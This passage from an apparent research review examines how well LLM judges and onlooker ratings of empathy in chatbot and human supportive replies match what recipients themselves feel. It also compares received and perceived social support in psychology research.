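where *r* is their correlation, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations (a measure of spread), and *d* is the difference between their averages. Suppose that experts and recipients order the replies fairly similarly, with *r* at 0.6, and that both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of one point. If their averages are equal, kappa is also 0.6. If the experts mark two points lower on average, it drops to 0.2.

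The experts' kappa of 0.11 could therefore mean that they preferred different replies than the recipients did, or mainly that they were stricter markers. A developer choosing between two chatbots can use a strict judge if it is equally strict with both, but not one that prefers the wrong replies. Reporting correlations as well as kappas would help distinguish these cases.

### Whose standard should a judge copy?

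The experts could be right even if recipients disagree with them about the replies. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, argue that a reply can feel supportive while doing something unhelpful that untrained people miss. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges rated each answer for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's account of what happened and who is to blame.

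The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. "He did two Christmases in four years. Ignore him" would probably count as endorsement, because it takes Ruth's side against her brother.

The LLM judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Lay raters, by majority vote, identified only 60 per cent of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had found, and they rated the friend and therapist versions as about equally helpful. If endorsement keeps people stuck in their grievances, a judge that agrees with experts could be a poor guide to how recipients feel at the time but a better guide to how they do later.

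That argument needs evidence from recipients, which Chi and colleagues do not have. Despite the title, the lay raters were onlookers, and the people who wrote the Reddit posts rated nothing. Nobody followed up the posters to see whether endorsement left them worse off, so the danger of endorsement is also a prediction, based on research on people who discuss their troubles together at length. Ruth might need someone to take her side before she can face the care home.

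*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) defends the opposite choice. Its researchers trained two lay annotators, rather than clinicians, to label about 1,300 health queries because they considered lay people closer to the patient's point of view. They cite earlier findings that patients and clinicians often disagree about how empathic the clinician was. The crowdworkers' closer agreement with recipients in Kumar and colleagues' data fits this view. But disagreement between patients and clinicians doesn't show that two graduates paid to label other people's queries judge empathy more like patients than like clinicians.

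### Reading a stranger's feelings

To judge whether a reply suits someone, onlookers have to work out how that person feels, and they are not very good at it. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed. Six onlookers and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. Agreement between the onlookers' majority label and the poster's own ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

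The models did better than the human raters, mainly because they missed fewer of the labels that authors had chosen. Averaged across emotions, the models found half of those labels. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author found 29 per cent, and strangers who differed on at least two of these found 24 per cent. But only 38 per cent of the labels the models assigned matched the author's, the same as for the similar strangers. For grief and sadness, which are very important in a support conversation, the similar strangers did as well as the models or better.

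These results support using a model over a hurried crowdworker, but they also show that hurried crowdworkers are a weak standard of comparison. The results concern the writers' emotions, not anyone's reaction to a reply. The writers also marked what they believed their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote them.

Polite wording may mislead onlookers in particular. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own reports of their emotions during service chats with labels from three onlookers. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. The onlookers often saw gratitude that the customers had not reported, possibly because the onlookers took "thank you" at face value. An onlooker who did the same with Ruth's "thanks, that helps" would conclude that a reply had worked.

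El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, report a more encouraging result. They tested whether models trained on onlookers' labels could predict speakers' own ratings of their emotions. The models could not predict how agitated or calm the speakers felt. Their agreement with speakers on how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was came to about 0.3 on a measure that runs up to 1, but rose to 0.6–0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. People who ask for support are usually talking about something that matters to them, so an onlooker may well be able to tell that Ruth feels bad. But the choice of reply may depend on a finer distinction, such as whether she feels guilty, angry or simply tired.

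### A jury in two languages

Agreement between a model and human raters can also fall sharply in a new setting. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) tested replies to messages about stress, panic, loneliness and displacement, in English and Ukrainian. A jury of three models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) rated the replies from 1 to 5, and a native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English rated a sample of 300. The correlation between the jury's and the human's scores was 0.20 for empathy, so the jury's scores explained about 4 per cent of the variance in the human's. The correlation was 0.15 for natural language and −0.10 for cultural fit, the latter not distinguishable from zero.

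When Meta's Llama model switched from English to Ukrainian, the human rater's average score for naturalness fell from 3.92 to 2.16, while the jury's fell only from 3.73 to 3.58. On cultural fit, the jury rated the Ukrainian replies from Llama and Google's Gemini higher than their English ones, while the human rated them more than a point lower. A developer who relied on the jury could conclude that both models were ready to comfort Ukrainian speakers.

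With only one human rater, we can't tell how closely a second would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues' figures were meaningful because they could be compared with agreement between humans. If two Ukrainian speakers' ratings would correlate at only 0.3, a jury's correlation of 0.2 is not so bad. Individual taste is a less likely explanation for the drop of almost two points in naturalness. GPT-4o wrote the messages, so there was no recipient whose opinion could have settled the matter.

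### Well liked by readers

The best-known result in this field is that people find AI replies more empathic than human ones, and it also comes largely from onlookers' ratings. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (April 2026) is a recent example. The researchers took 101 Reddit posts and collected replies from three language models and from 27 people with psychology or related degrees. They asked the people to write as a close friend would. On a five-point empathy scale, the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human ones 3.71.

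The researchers then labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation or advice, and looked for recurring sequences. In the template they found, a reply may open with sympathy, then paraphrases the problem and validates the person's feelings. After that, it alternates between advice or information and further encouragement. This template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies and 40 per cent of the human replies. In a second study with 1,000 posts and newer models, it matched 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies, but only 6 per cent of replies by Reddit users.

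The forum stranger's answer to Ruth begins this way, with sympathy, a paraphrase and "Of course it's hard". The friend's text includes an offer to do something in person, a tactic missing from the template. GPT-4 Turbo, which can't do anything in person, never made such an offer. None of the first study's models described a similar experience of their own, whereas 68 per cent of the Reddit users' replies did.

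The empathy ratings came from 500 people recruited online, who each read between four and eight replies to strangers' posts. The researchers expect the template behind the replies to become noticeable after several conversations, so these raters had little chance to notice it. Someone who confides in a chatbot every week sees the template repeatedly, filled in with their own problems. A reply that reads well once could seem hollow by the tenth time, and ratings of single replies would not show this.

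The paper compares its result with a pooled estimate by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues from *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, a companion paper to their review *AI-Generated Empathy*. Across 19 comparisons, AI replies were rated higher than human ones, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.54. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 times in 100.

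The review describes this research as examining how "the empathy recipient" perceives replies. The 500 readers in the template study had not received any replies themselves, yet the study presents their ratings as a replication of the same finding. A pooled figure can't be read as a measure of felt empathy unless it separates readers from recipients.

Ong also gives reasons for the AI advantage that ratings of a single reply can't capture. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he mentions being able to text a chatbot at 2 a.m. and keep talking for as long as he needs. That might matter more to Ruth late at night than the wording of any one message.

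In a health care review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026) found 15 studies that compared the two on empathy, using questions or messages from real patients. The AI scored higher in 13. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, although the size of the advantage varied enormously between studies. The raters in all 15 were onlookers, including doctors, students, lay people and patients standing in for the original ones. Fourteen studies used an unvalidated measure, often a single question. Even in a study of more than 2,000 live enquiries at a hospital reception, where the patients were present, the empathy scores came from other people who read the transcripts.

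### Imagined recipients and real ones

Communication researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, using a measure called verbal person-centredness. *Say you'll be there*, a study of young adults' friendships, describes it as the extent to which a message expresses care, concern, validation or encouragement to ease someone's distress. Researchers grade it on a nine-level scale. It is close to what empathy scorers try to measure, so its record as a predictor is relevant to empathy scores too.

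High and Dillard pooled 23 studies of person-centred messages in a 2012 meta-analysis. Messages that were more person-centred were associated with better actual outcomes for the people who received them, which supports the idea that wording matters. But person-centredness was more strongly associated with perceived effectiveness, or how helpful people judged a message to be. Anyone who validates a score against judgements of helpfulness will therefore tend to overestimate how well it predicts a change in how people feel.

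Research on persuasion suggests that people's judgements of a message can be only loosely related to its effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people thought a message was and their attitudes, even after correcting for unreliable measurement. That is about 17 per cent of the variance. Persuading someone is a different task from comforting them, so the figure itself may not apply to comforting.

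High and Dillard also found that the link between person-centredness and outcomes was weaker in studies that used confederates, people trained by the researchers to act as supporters. In that design, participants talk about a real problem and receive a live response. The usual alternative is to have participants read about a problem, imagine that it is theirs and rate a written reply. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used this second design. Its participants read a case of verbal harassment and a response to it, then rated statements such as "I feel heard". Their answers to the three statements on feeling heard were extremely consistent, at 0.96 out of a possible 1, but the statements measured how readers imagined the response would feel.

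There is good reason to expect imagined recipients to be easier to please than real ones. A reader judges only the wording, whereas a person in real distress is also affected by their history, mood and other worries. Readers may also know what a caring message is supposed to sound like and rate it highly for matching. On the other hand, live conversations contain more random variation, and a confederate may not keep to the intended level of person-centredness. Either would weaken the observed link even if wording mattered just as much to real recipients.

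Experiments that control the replies a real recipient gets can test whether wording changes what the recipient feels, which a panel of readers cannot do. In *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time*, 281 people talked with a computerised supporter whose messages were either high or low in person-centredness. *Explaining the Durable Effects of Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Communication* studied 255 pairs of people in laboratory conversations, varied how person-centred the supporter was and followed up three weeks later.

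They still leave out most of what goes on between people who know each other. *Say you'll be there* criticizes the field for relying on confederates, because a trained supporter follows instructions while friends keep adjusting to each other as they talk. Ruth's friend could text her thirteen blunt words because they had known each other for four years, but the same text from a confederate would seem rude.

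## Felt empathy: scores compared with the ratings of the person in the conversation

To test an empathy score directly, researchers must ask the people in a conversation how much empathy they received and check whether the score predicts their answers. Kumar and colleagues had such answers for fifty exchanges but compared them only with onlookers' ratings. A handful of other studies have compared participants' answers with software scores. The correlations range from near zero to almost 0.5, and much of the difference comes from what the studies asked people and how much of the conversation the software was given.

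### Partners who discussed the news

In *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection*, Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) describe a competition to predict psychological ratings from text. Crowdworkers read a news article about harm to a person, a group or the natural world, wrote a short essay about it, and then discussed it by text with another crowdworker or a chatbot. Afterwards they rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7. Four teams tried to predict these ratings from the conversations. The correlations between their predictions and the actual ratings were 0.193, 0.191, 0.172 and 0.012, none of which was statistically significant.

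The same competition had easier targets. One was the empathy in each turn of the conversations, as rated by three onlookers. The best team reached 0.582 on this, and the organisers' baseline model reached 0.694. Another was how much empathy the essay writers said they felt for the victims in the news. The best team reached 0.523, and the baseline, which had extra training data from earlier years, reached 0.629. The texts evidently held plenty of information about what onlookers noticed and what writers felt, but the teams found much less in them about how partners had judged each other.

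The comparison between 0.19 and 0.58 is uncertain, partly because the partners' track had only 67 conversations to test on, while the onlookers' track had 2,316 turns. If each conversation supplied one rating, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.193 (roughly, the range of underlying correlations that fit the data) runs from about −0.05 to 0.41, which includes both no correlation and a moderate one. Giorgi and colleagues call the task underpowered, meaning that it had too few cases to detect a correlation of this size reliably. One partner's answer to one question is also likely to be noisier than the ratings of three onlookers.

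A bigger problem is that the partners' ratings don't quite measure felt empathy, whichever published description of the question is right. Giorgi and colleagues say that participants rated their partner's empathy towards the victim in the article. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from the same project, quotes the question as whether the partner "had genuine empathy", with no mention of who it was for. If Ruth and her friend had spent the evening texting about a flood abroad, Ruth could rate her friend's empathy for the flood victims highly and still feel that her friend had ignored everything she said.

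Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate both sides of 155 conversations from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. Its ratings correlated with those of the people in the conversations at 0.20 when the partner was human and 0.06 when the partner was a chatbot. The teams' older methods therefore don't seem to be the only reason for the weak result, although GPT-4o was given the same awkward question and the sample was similarly small.

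### People who rated their own chatbot conversations

Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, came closer to measuring how supported users felt. They asked employees of a large technology company to talk to a chatbot whenever they wanted help, at least five times over about four weeks. The 109 people who finished the study had 695 conversations. About 30 per cent concerned personal issues and 26 per cent problems at work, and the rest were information tasks such as writing or learning a skill. After each conversation, users rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on seven dimensions of empathy, including recognising their emotions, understanding their point of view, responding appropriately and remembering what they had said earlier. They could mark a dimension as not applicable.

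The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the 672 conversations that they could fully anonymise. Its prompt contained the entire conversation, definitions of the seven dimensions and the five-point rating guide, but not the users' survey answers about their mood, their attitudes to AI or how much empathy they had wanted. For each conversation, the researchers averaged the user's ratings across dimensions and replies and compared the result with GPT-4o's rating. Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order, averaged 0.369 over ten runs.

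That is a real but modest success. GPT-4o chose the exact level for 48.7 per cent of the conversations, but answering "very good" every time would have been right for 47 per cent. It came within one level for 96 per cent, but answering "good" every time would have done so for 97 per cent, because only 20 of the 672 conversations fell into the two lowest levels. A company would most want to find those 20, but they are too few to show whether GPT-4o can identify such conversations.

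Users' overall empathy ratings at the end of the conversation were 0.66 points lower when they had marked at least one reply as poor, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the user's background. The researchers describe this difference, 1.14 standard deviations, as large. A score that averages over replies will tend to hide such failures. If one reply in ten drops from 4 to 1, the average falls by only 0.3. However, the same person gave both the reply ratings and the overall rating within minutes, so a general bad impression could explain some of the link between them.

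Users' ratings had no significant relationship with reply length, but Jisun's GPT-4o judge rated longer replies higher. The two studies used different conversations, but if the difference is real, such a judge would be giving higher scores for something recipients don't care about.

Some influences on the ratings never appeared in the conversation. One user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a leadership style, and got advice about adopting a child. The same user marked the chatbot down for not suggesting videos, which they had never asked for. People also differed in how generously they rated, which GPT-4o could not have known from one transcript. In the researchers' statistical model, the measured factors accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in overall ratings, and stable differences between users accounted for about another 20 per cent.

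The comments do show which parts of the text affected people. One user told the chatbot they felt overwhelmed by its list of seven suggestions. It apologised and sent a list of three more, and the user called the empathy "superficial". Another felt heard because the chatbot remembered that they had been taking their dog on shorter walks. A scorer can easily credit an apology wherever it appears. But judging whether the apology makes sense requires knowing what the person said two messages earlier, and a scorer that takes one reply at a time, with or without the post it answers, doesn't have that information.

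### Clients and their counsellors

Psychotherapy researchers have long asked clients about the therapeutic alliance, which consists of the client and therapist's agreement on the goals of therapy, their agreement on the tasks for reaching those goals, and their personal bond. Questions about the bond come close to measuring felt empathy, although the alliance as a whole is broader.

In *Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing in Psychotherapy Research*, Goldberg, Flemotomos and colleagues (2020) tried to predict clients' alliance ratings from what people said in the session. The data covered 1,235 sessions between 386 clients and 40 therapists at a university counselling centre. Clients answered four questions, including whether the therapist "really understands me". Software transcribed the recordings, and a regression model learned which words and pairs of words went with high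 or low ratings. On sessions the model had not been trained on, its predictions correlated with the clients' ratings at a rho of 0.15 when it used the therapist's speech and 0.11 when it used the client's. The model's average squared error with the therapist's speech was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for guessing the average rating every time.

This model wasn't an empathy scorer. It learned from clients' own ratings, which ought to give it an advantage over a scorer that learned from onlookers. But the study made the task hard in other ways:

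- The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 36 per cent.
- Clients rated each session just before the next one, so they were relying on memory, and a client who never came back left the last session unrated.
- Most ratings were high, with an average of 5.47 out of 7, which left little variation to predict.
- No therapist appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model could not gain anything by picking up a particular therapist's way of talking.

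Counting words is also a crude way to represent an hour of conversation. "Feeling" was among the 15 terms most strongly associated with low ratings, and "husband" was among the 15 most strongly associated with high ones. Goldberg and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from these lists because the full model used far more terms.

A newer study, *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), got much better results. It used 793 written sessions between 82 clients and professional counsellors on a Chinese online platform. Clients completed a 12-question alliance form after each session. GPT-4o's predictions, made without training on these sessions, correlated with the clients' ratings at 0.43 for goals, 0.48 for tasks and 0.37 for the bond. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well (0.42, 0.49 and 0.40).

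Several differences from the 2020 study probably helped. The two people communicated only in writing, so the transcripts were complete. Clients gave their ratings after the session instead of before the next one. A large language model can also use the meaning of the whole exchange, including what the client says. In one session that the client rated poorly, they had told the counsellor, "I still don't know what to do." An empathy scorer that reads only the helper's words would have missed that remark. EPITOME's classifier rates the forum stranger's reply before Ruth has answered it. If she wrote back "that's not really what I meant", a judge with the whole thread would have far better evidence about how she felt.

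GPT-4o was better at ranking sessions than at predicting clients' exact ratings. Its mean squared error on goals was 2.03, while guessing the overall average every time would have given an error of about 1.04, based on the spread of the clients' ratings. Each client contributed nearly ten sessions on average, so a model's scores could correlate well with the ratings if it distinguished contented clients from discontented ones, even if it couldn't tell any one client's good sessions from the bad.

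The counsellors' own alliance ratings correlated with their clients' at only 0.30 for goals, 0.30 for tasks and 0.22 for the bond. After each fifty-minute session, the counsellors filled in their own version of the form about how they saw the relationship, and they weren't asked to predict the client's answers. The low correlations therefore don't show that GPT-4o understood the clients better than the counsellors did. The paper also presents a smaller model, trained on client ratings, with correlations more than 70 per cent above the counsellors'. That result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which version of the model to keep by its correlation on the same sessions they then used to evaluate it.

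The bond is the part of the alliance closest to felt empathy, and GPT-4o's correlation of 0.37 for it is almost the same as its 0.369 in SENSE-7. The two studies had very different participants and used different kinds of correlation, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, 0.3 to 0.4 is a reasonable estimate of the correlation a general-purpose model of that generation could achieve from a full transcript. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and may well do better, at least on the part of a person's reaction that shows in the text.

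A title or abstract may not make clear whether a study asked the clients anything. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports that LLM ratings of therapists' empathy agreed well with human annotators' ratings (intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.75) and had small associations with "client outcomes". These outcomes were self-disclosure and negative emotion, which the LLMs also measured from the transcripts. A client who opens up may feel understood, but the study didn't use clients' own reports of whether they did.

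### Substitutes for the recipient

If recipients are hard to reach, researchers might ask helpers for ratings instead. Hasan and colleagues tested how well a listener's feelings match the speaker's experience, without using a text scorer. Eighteen people at a university formed 34 speaker–listener pairs. The speaker described a recent emotional experience face to face, and the listener responded naturally. Listeners rated how much empathy they had felt during the conversation and how empathic they were in general. Speakers rated how much empathy they had received.

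The empathy listeners felt during the conversation did not reliably predict any of the speakers' ratings. Speakers gave listeners who described themselves as generally empathic higher ratings for showing care and compassion and for putting them at ease, but not significantly higher ratings for really listening or for fully understanding their issues. With only 15 different listeners, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, and one or two unusually kind people could have produced the results for general empathy. But the pattern fits Barrett-Lennard's expectation that much is lost between the helper's inner response and the other person's awareness of it. It also counts against using helpers' reports of their own empathy as ground truth for what recipients feel.

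Another substitute is a reader who imagines being the recipient. In *Empathy on Demand*, the study of support after verbal harassment, GPT-4o scored 3,652 replies written by language models, mental health professionals and lay people. The outcome ratings came from 431 people recruited online. The paper calls them recipients, but they only imagined the harassment and the request for support.

GPT-4o gave the language models' replies an average of 5.92 out of 7 for emotional validation, compared with 2.60 for the lay people's and 2.44 for the professionals'. The readers ranked the three groups in the same order, but their averages were 5.25, 4.38 and 4.07, so the models led by about one point instead of more than three. The readers saw only 54 replies, which the researchers had selected to be typical of each group in length and GPT-4o score. This excluded unusually warm human replies and unusually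 flat AI ones, which would have made a harder test. The results were similar among the 239 readers who had experienced online harassment. Their experience may have helped them imagine the situation, but the replies weren't about anything that had happened to them.

### Could noise hide a stronger link?

Because random error lowers correlations, someone who wants to defend empathy scores could argue that these figures understate the real connection. Suppose a score consists of a true part plus random error, and a recipient's rating does too. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true parts, they widen the spread of both measures but add nothing to the tendency of the two to rise and fall together. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the true part. It follows that

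*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of score × reliability of rating).

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction for attenuation:

*r*(true) = *r*(observed) / √(reliability of score × reliability of rating).

The best system in the WASSA competition had an observed correlation of 0.19. If the score had a reliability of 0.7 and the partners' ratings 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to 0.19 / √0.35, or about 0.32. The variance explained would rise from under 4 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the link would still be weak. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.7 with the same score reliability, the partners' ratings would need a reliability of about 0.1, meaning that about 90 per cent of their variance was noise.

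The two reliabilities are assumptions. Each partner answered only one question, so we can't estimate the reliability of their ratings by splitting the answers into halves and checking whether they agree. The correction increases both the estimate and its uncertainty. With the same reliabilities, the confidence interval widens from (−0.05, 0.41) to (−0.08, 0.70).

Where researchers did ask several questions, the answers were very consistent. The four alliance questions in Goldberg and colleagues' study had an internal consistency of 0.90. If we use that as the reliability of the clients' ratings and assume 0.7 for the model's predictions, the correlation of 0.15 rises only to about 0.19. Internal consistency can overstate reliability, however, because a client's temporary bad mood might lower all four answers together, and the formula would include that effect in the true rating.

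We want to predict what Ruth felt, and her rating is an imperfect record of that, so it makes sense to correct for the rating's unreliability. This correction alone raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.27. Also correcting for noise in the score gives the correlation that a perfectly reliable version of the score would have, but a developer has to use the score as it is.

A lack of variety in the ratings is a better explanation for some of the low correlations. In SENSE-7, 90 per cent of the conversations were rated good or very good. A test with more poor conversations might well have produced a higher correlation, just as height predicts basketball ability better across a whole school than among the players on one team. The correction for attenuation does not adjust for this lack of variety.

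### Ranking chatbots with a weak score

Another defence of text-based scores is that they can be good enough when averaged over many people, even if they are nearly useless for one person. A company choosing between two chatbots, for example, needs to know which one leaves people feeling better understood on the whole.

Suppose that recipients' ratings of felt empathy average 3.6 for chatbot A and 3.4 for chatbot B, with a standard deviation of one point for each. A scorer's marks have the same averages and standard deviations, but their correlation with recipients' ratings is only 0.19 within each chatbot and about 0.20 across all replies. If one reply from each chatbot is scored, A will get the higher mark about 56 times in 100. If 100 replies from each are scored, A will have the higher average about 92 times in 100, because high and low errors largely cancel out. With 1,000 replies from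 each, A will almost always have the higher average.

This works only if the errors are independent from one reply to the next. Suppose B opens every reply with a sentence of sympathy that the scorer rewards with an extra 0.4 points and that recipients ignore. B's average mark is now 3.8, although people still feel better understood by A. All of B's replies share the error, so averaging can't remove it. Larger samples only make the company more confident in the wrong choice:

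| Replies scored from each chatbot | Chance of picking A, no bias | Chance of picking A, 0.4-point bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 100 | 92% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

This would be hard to detect from the correlations. Adding the same amount to all of B's marks leaves the correlation within each chatbot at 0.19 and lowers the correlation across all the replies only from 0.20 to 0.18.

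Liu and colleagues' data contain a real case of this. People rated their human partners at 5.42 out of 7 for empathy on average and the chatbots at 4.04. The researchers ran several scorers on the same conversations, including GPT-4o and classifiers for EPITOME's three mechanisms:

| Scorer | Correlation with ratings of human partners | Correlation with ratings of chatbots | Average score, humans | Average score, chatbots |
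|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.06 | 4.98 | 4.10 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Interpretations | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Explorations | −0.16 | −0.17 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Within each group, the classifier for emotional reactions had the highest correlations with people's ratings, but it scored chatbots above humans, while people rated humans higher. Its correlation fell to −0.02 when the groups were combined. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to act like a highly empathetic person, which may have led them to use the kind of sympathetic phrase that this classifier scores highly. The classifier for interpretations scored humans above chatbots, as people did, but among the chatbot conversations it tended to give higher scores to those that people found less empathic. Higher scores for explorations went with slightly lower ratings in both groups.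 Replies with strong explorations also got fewer likes on TalkLife.

GPT-4o is the best example in favour of averaging, because its scores put the same group ahead on empathy as people's ratings did, even though it was weak on individual conversations. But there were only two groups, so a random guess would have ordered them correctly half the time. People could also see the label "Bot:" beside the chatbot's messages, and such a label can lower empathy ratings by itself. GPT-4o didn't have the label, but when the researchers had it guess which participants were chatbots, it was right 61 per cent of the time. It may have marked down text that seemed machine-written, while people marked down text they knew to be machine-written, in which case the two would agree without having judged empathy in the same way. The paper's combined correlation for GPT-4o, 0.07, is also puzzlingly low, since two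 groups that differ in the same direction on both measures should raise the combined figure.

The chatbot ranked highest on empathy may not be the one people prefer, even if the ranking is correct. In the same data, people rated conversations with chatbots as better overall than conversations with humans, although they found the chatbots less empathic.

Developers do seem able to change average felt empathy when they try. Suh and colleagues randomly assigned their participants to one of four chatbots without telling them which. Two of these used the same GPT-4 model, but one had extra instructions to show empathy. Users rated that version 0.35 points higher on the five-point scale. Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in their exercise-coaching study, but the results were too uncertain to establish a difference. Their 13 remaining participants used three versions of a coach, each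 for a week at a time, over six weeks. Empathy ratings averaged 4.62 for the version instructed not to be empathetic, 4.79 for the standard version and 4.96 for the most empathetic. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.8, and participants often struggled to tell the versions apart.

A scorer can be trusted to rank chatbots only if its averages track recipients' averages across many different chatbots. Another thousand conversations with the same two chatbots would make their averages more precise but would still provide only one comparison. Even a scorer that ranks existing chatbots well might be a poor target for tuning, because training a model to raise its score reinforces whatever the scorer rewards, including features that recipients ignore. If the scorer gives extra credit for opening with sympathy, the trained model will do so more often, and its average score will rise whether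 or not recipients feel better understood.

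## Received support and perceived support: why acts and beliefs come apart

Since the early 1980s, psychology researchers have compared the help people receive with how supported they believe they are, and the two match only loosely. Some of their explanations for this gap also apply to written replies, where empathy scores are only weakly linked to recipients' ratings.

### Counting acts and asking about beliefs

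Researchers usually measure received support with an inventory of helpful acts. The widely used Inventory of Socially Supportive Behaviors (ISSB) lists acts such as "Provided you with some transportation" and "Expressed interest and concern in your well-being". People mark how often each one happened in the past month.

Scales of perceived support measure whether people believe help would come if they needed it. In the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List (ISEL), people judge general statements, such as the earlier one about having several people they trust to help. In the Social Support Questionnaire (SSQ), they answer questions such as "Whom can you really count on to console you when you are very upset?" and then report how satisfied they are with that support.

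Someone whose life is going smoothly may have received almost no help this month and still be sure three friends would come at once if she called. Ruth might have had lifts and phone calls every week but suspect they will stop once her mother has settled in.

*The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support* (Haber, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) pooled 24 correlations between the ISSB, a measure of received support, and scales of perceived support. The average correlation was 0.32, or 0.35 after correction for unreliable measurement, which means the two measures share about 12 per cent of their variance. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, partly because the studies used different scales of perceived support. The corrected average was 0.45 for the ISEL, which covers several specific kinds of help, and 0.28 for the SSQ's satisfaction ratings. The researchers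 expected a stronger correlation when people rated named individuals instead of their whole network, but it was slightly weaker (0.31 against 0.37).

Poor memory is unlikely to be the main reason that received and perceived support correlate at only 0.35 on average. In a study that Haber and colleagues cite, recipients' ISSB answers correlated at 0.75 with those of the people who had helped them. If anything, 0.35 may be too high, because the same person filled in both questionnaires and a good mood could raise both scores.

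Received and perceived support may match more closely among family caregivers. Gutiérrez-Sánchez, López-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers*, pooled ten studies with 2,142 caregivers and found a correlation of 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.56. Three of the studies measured both kinds of support with a single questionnaire, which could inflate the correlation. The paper reports no variation between studies beyond chance, but the interval would then be much narrower, about 0.39 to 0.46. The correlation probably does differ between groups of caregivers.

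Perceived support also correlates more strongly with psychological adjustment than received support does, according to *Social support and psychological adjustment* (2024), which combined 60 meta-analyses covering more than 2,700 studies and 2.1 million people. Adjustment was a broad category that included depression, stress and burnout. Its correlation with social support of all kinds was 0.24, or about 6 per cent of the variance, and fell to 0.17 in the six meta-analyses that controlled for other relevant factors.

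Wethington and Kessler (1986) had found the same ranking in a national survey of how people adjusted to stressful events. They suggested that received help may work by strengthening the belief that help is available, although a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Yeo, Lansford and Rudolph (2025) provide some evidence about timing for perceived support in *How does perceived social support relate to human thriving*, where they found that it was associated with later as well as current thriving.

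The help people expect predicts more than the help they got, which seems odd. Psychologists have offered several explanations, and more than one may be right.

### People in worse trouble get more help

Trouble causes distress and also brings offers of help, so the two can rise together even when the help works. Suppose six people have troubles of three sizes, and every act of help lowers a person's distress by exactly one point:

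| Person | Distress without help | Acts of help | Distress with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 3 | 6 |

A and B have equally serious troubles, and B, who got one more act of help, is a point less distressed. The same is true of C and D, and of E and F. Across all six people, however, acts of help correlate with final distress at 0.66, so a researcher who had only the last two columns might conclude that help increases distress.

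Let *T* be a person's distress without help, *A* the number of acts and *h* the relief from each one. Final distress is then *T* − *hA*, and the slope of the line that predicts it from the number of acts is

cov(*A*, *T*) / var(*A*) − *h*.

The first term is how much underlying trouble rises with each extra act. In the example it is 2.18 and *h* is 1, so each extra act goes with 1.18 points more distress. Help will look harmful whenever the first term is larger than *h*, even if every act does good.

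Studies that take need into account support this explanation. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* cites work by Melrose and colleagues in which received support was more strongly associated with mental health once they considered whether people had needed it. In the paper's own data, which came from repeated reports of mood in daily life, recent practical help was associated with less negative mood, but a person's average level of practical help was not. People who get a lot of practical help over a long period may have lasting problems.

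Many diary studies can't make this adjustment because they record only whether support occurred that day. As *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* points out, a "no" could mean that nothing went wrong, or that something went wrong and the partner was unkind about it.

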